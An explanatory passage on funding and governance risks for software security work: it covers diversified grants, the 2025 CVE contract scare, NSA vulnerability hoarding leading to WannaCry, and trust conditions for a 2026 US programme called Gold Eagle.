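Mixed funding can make a project's income steadier. Suppose a project relies on one grant that has a 20% chance of not being renewed each year. If two unrelated funders each pay half instead, with the same 20% risk, the chance of losing everything falls to 4%. The chance of losing exactly half is 32%, so the project still needs savings, but it can probably keep its most important maintainer on the remaining half.

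Slow renewal can disrupt a programme even when nobody wants it to end. Security staff worldwide use the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw an identification number. In April 2025, the non-profit that runs the list warned that its US government contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. A lapse could have left scanners, suppliers and hospitals without common names for new flaws.

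Governments also keep some of what they learn secret. The UK institute tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers, and has good reason to withhold attacks that still work. But intelligence agencies may want to keep a flaw secret to exploit it themselves. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years. In 2017, someone published the agency's stolen tool for exploiting it, and a month later criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in England. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

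The same conflict could affect Gold Eagle, a US government programme launched in July 2026 to collect and repair software vulnerabilities. Poireault reports that the Department of Defense is due to take part alongside CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Involving the military could bring expertise and speed, but the department includes the National Security Agency. Researchers would have more reason to trust Gold Eagle if it promised to tell the affected project about every reported flaw within a few days, and let an independent auditor check that it had.
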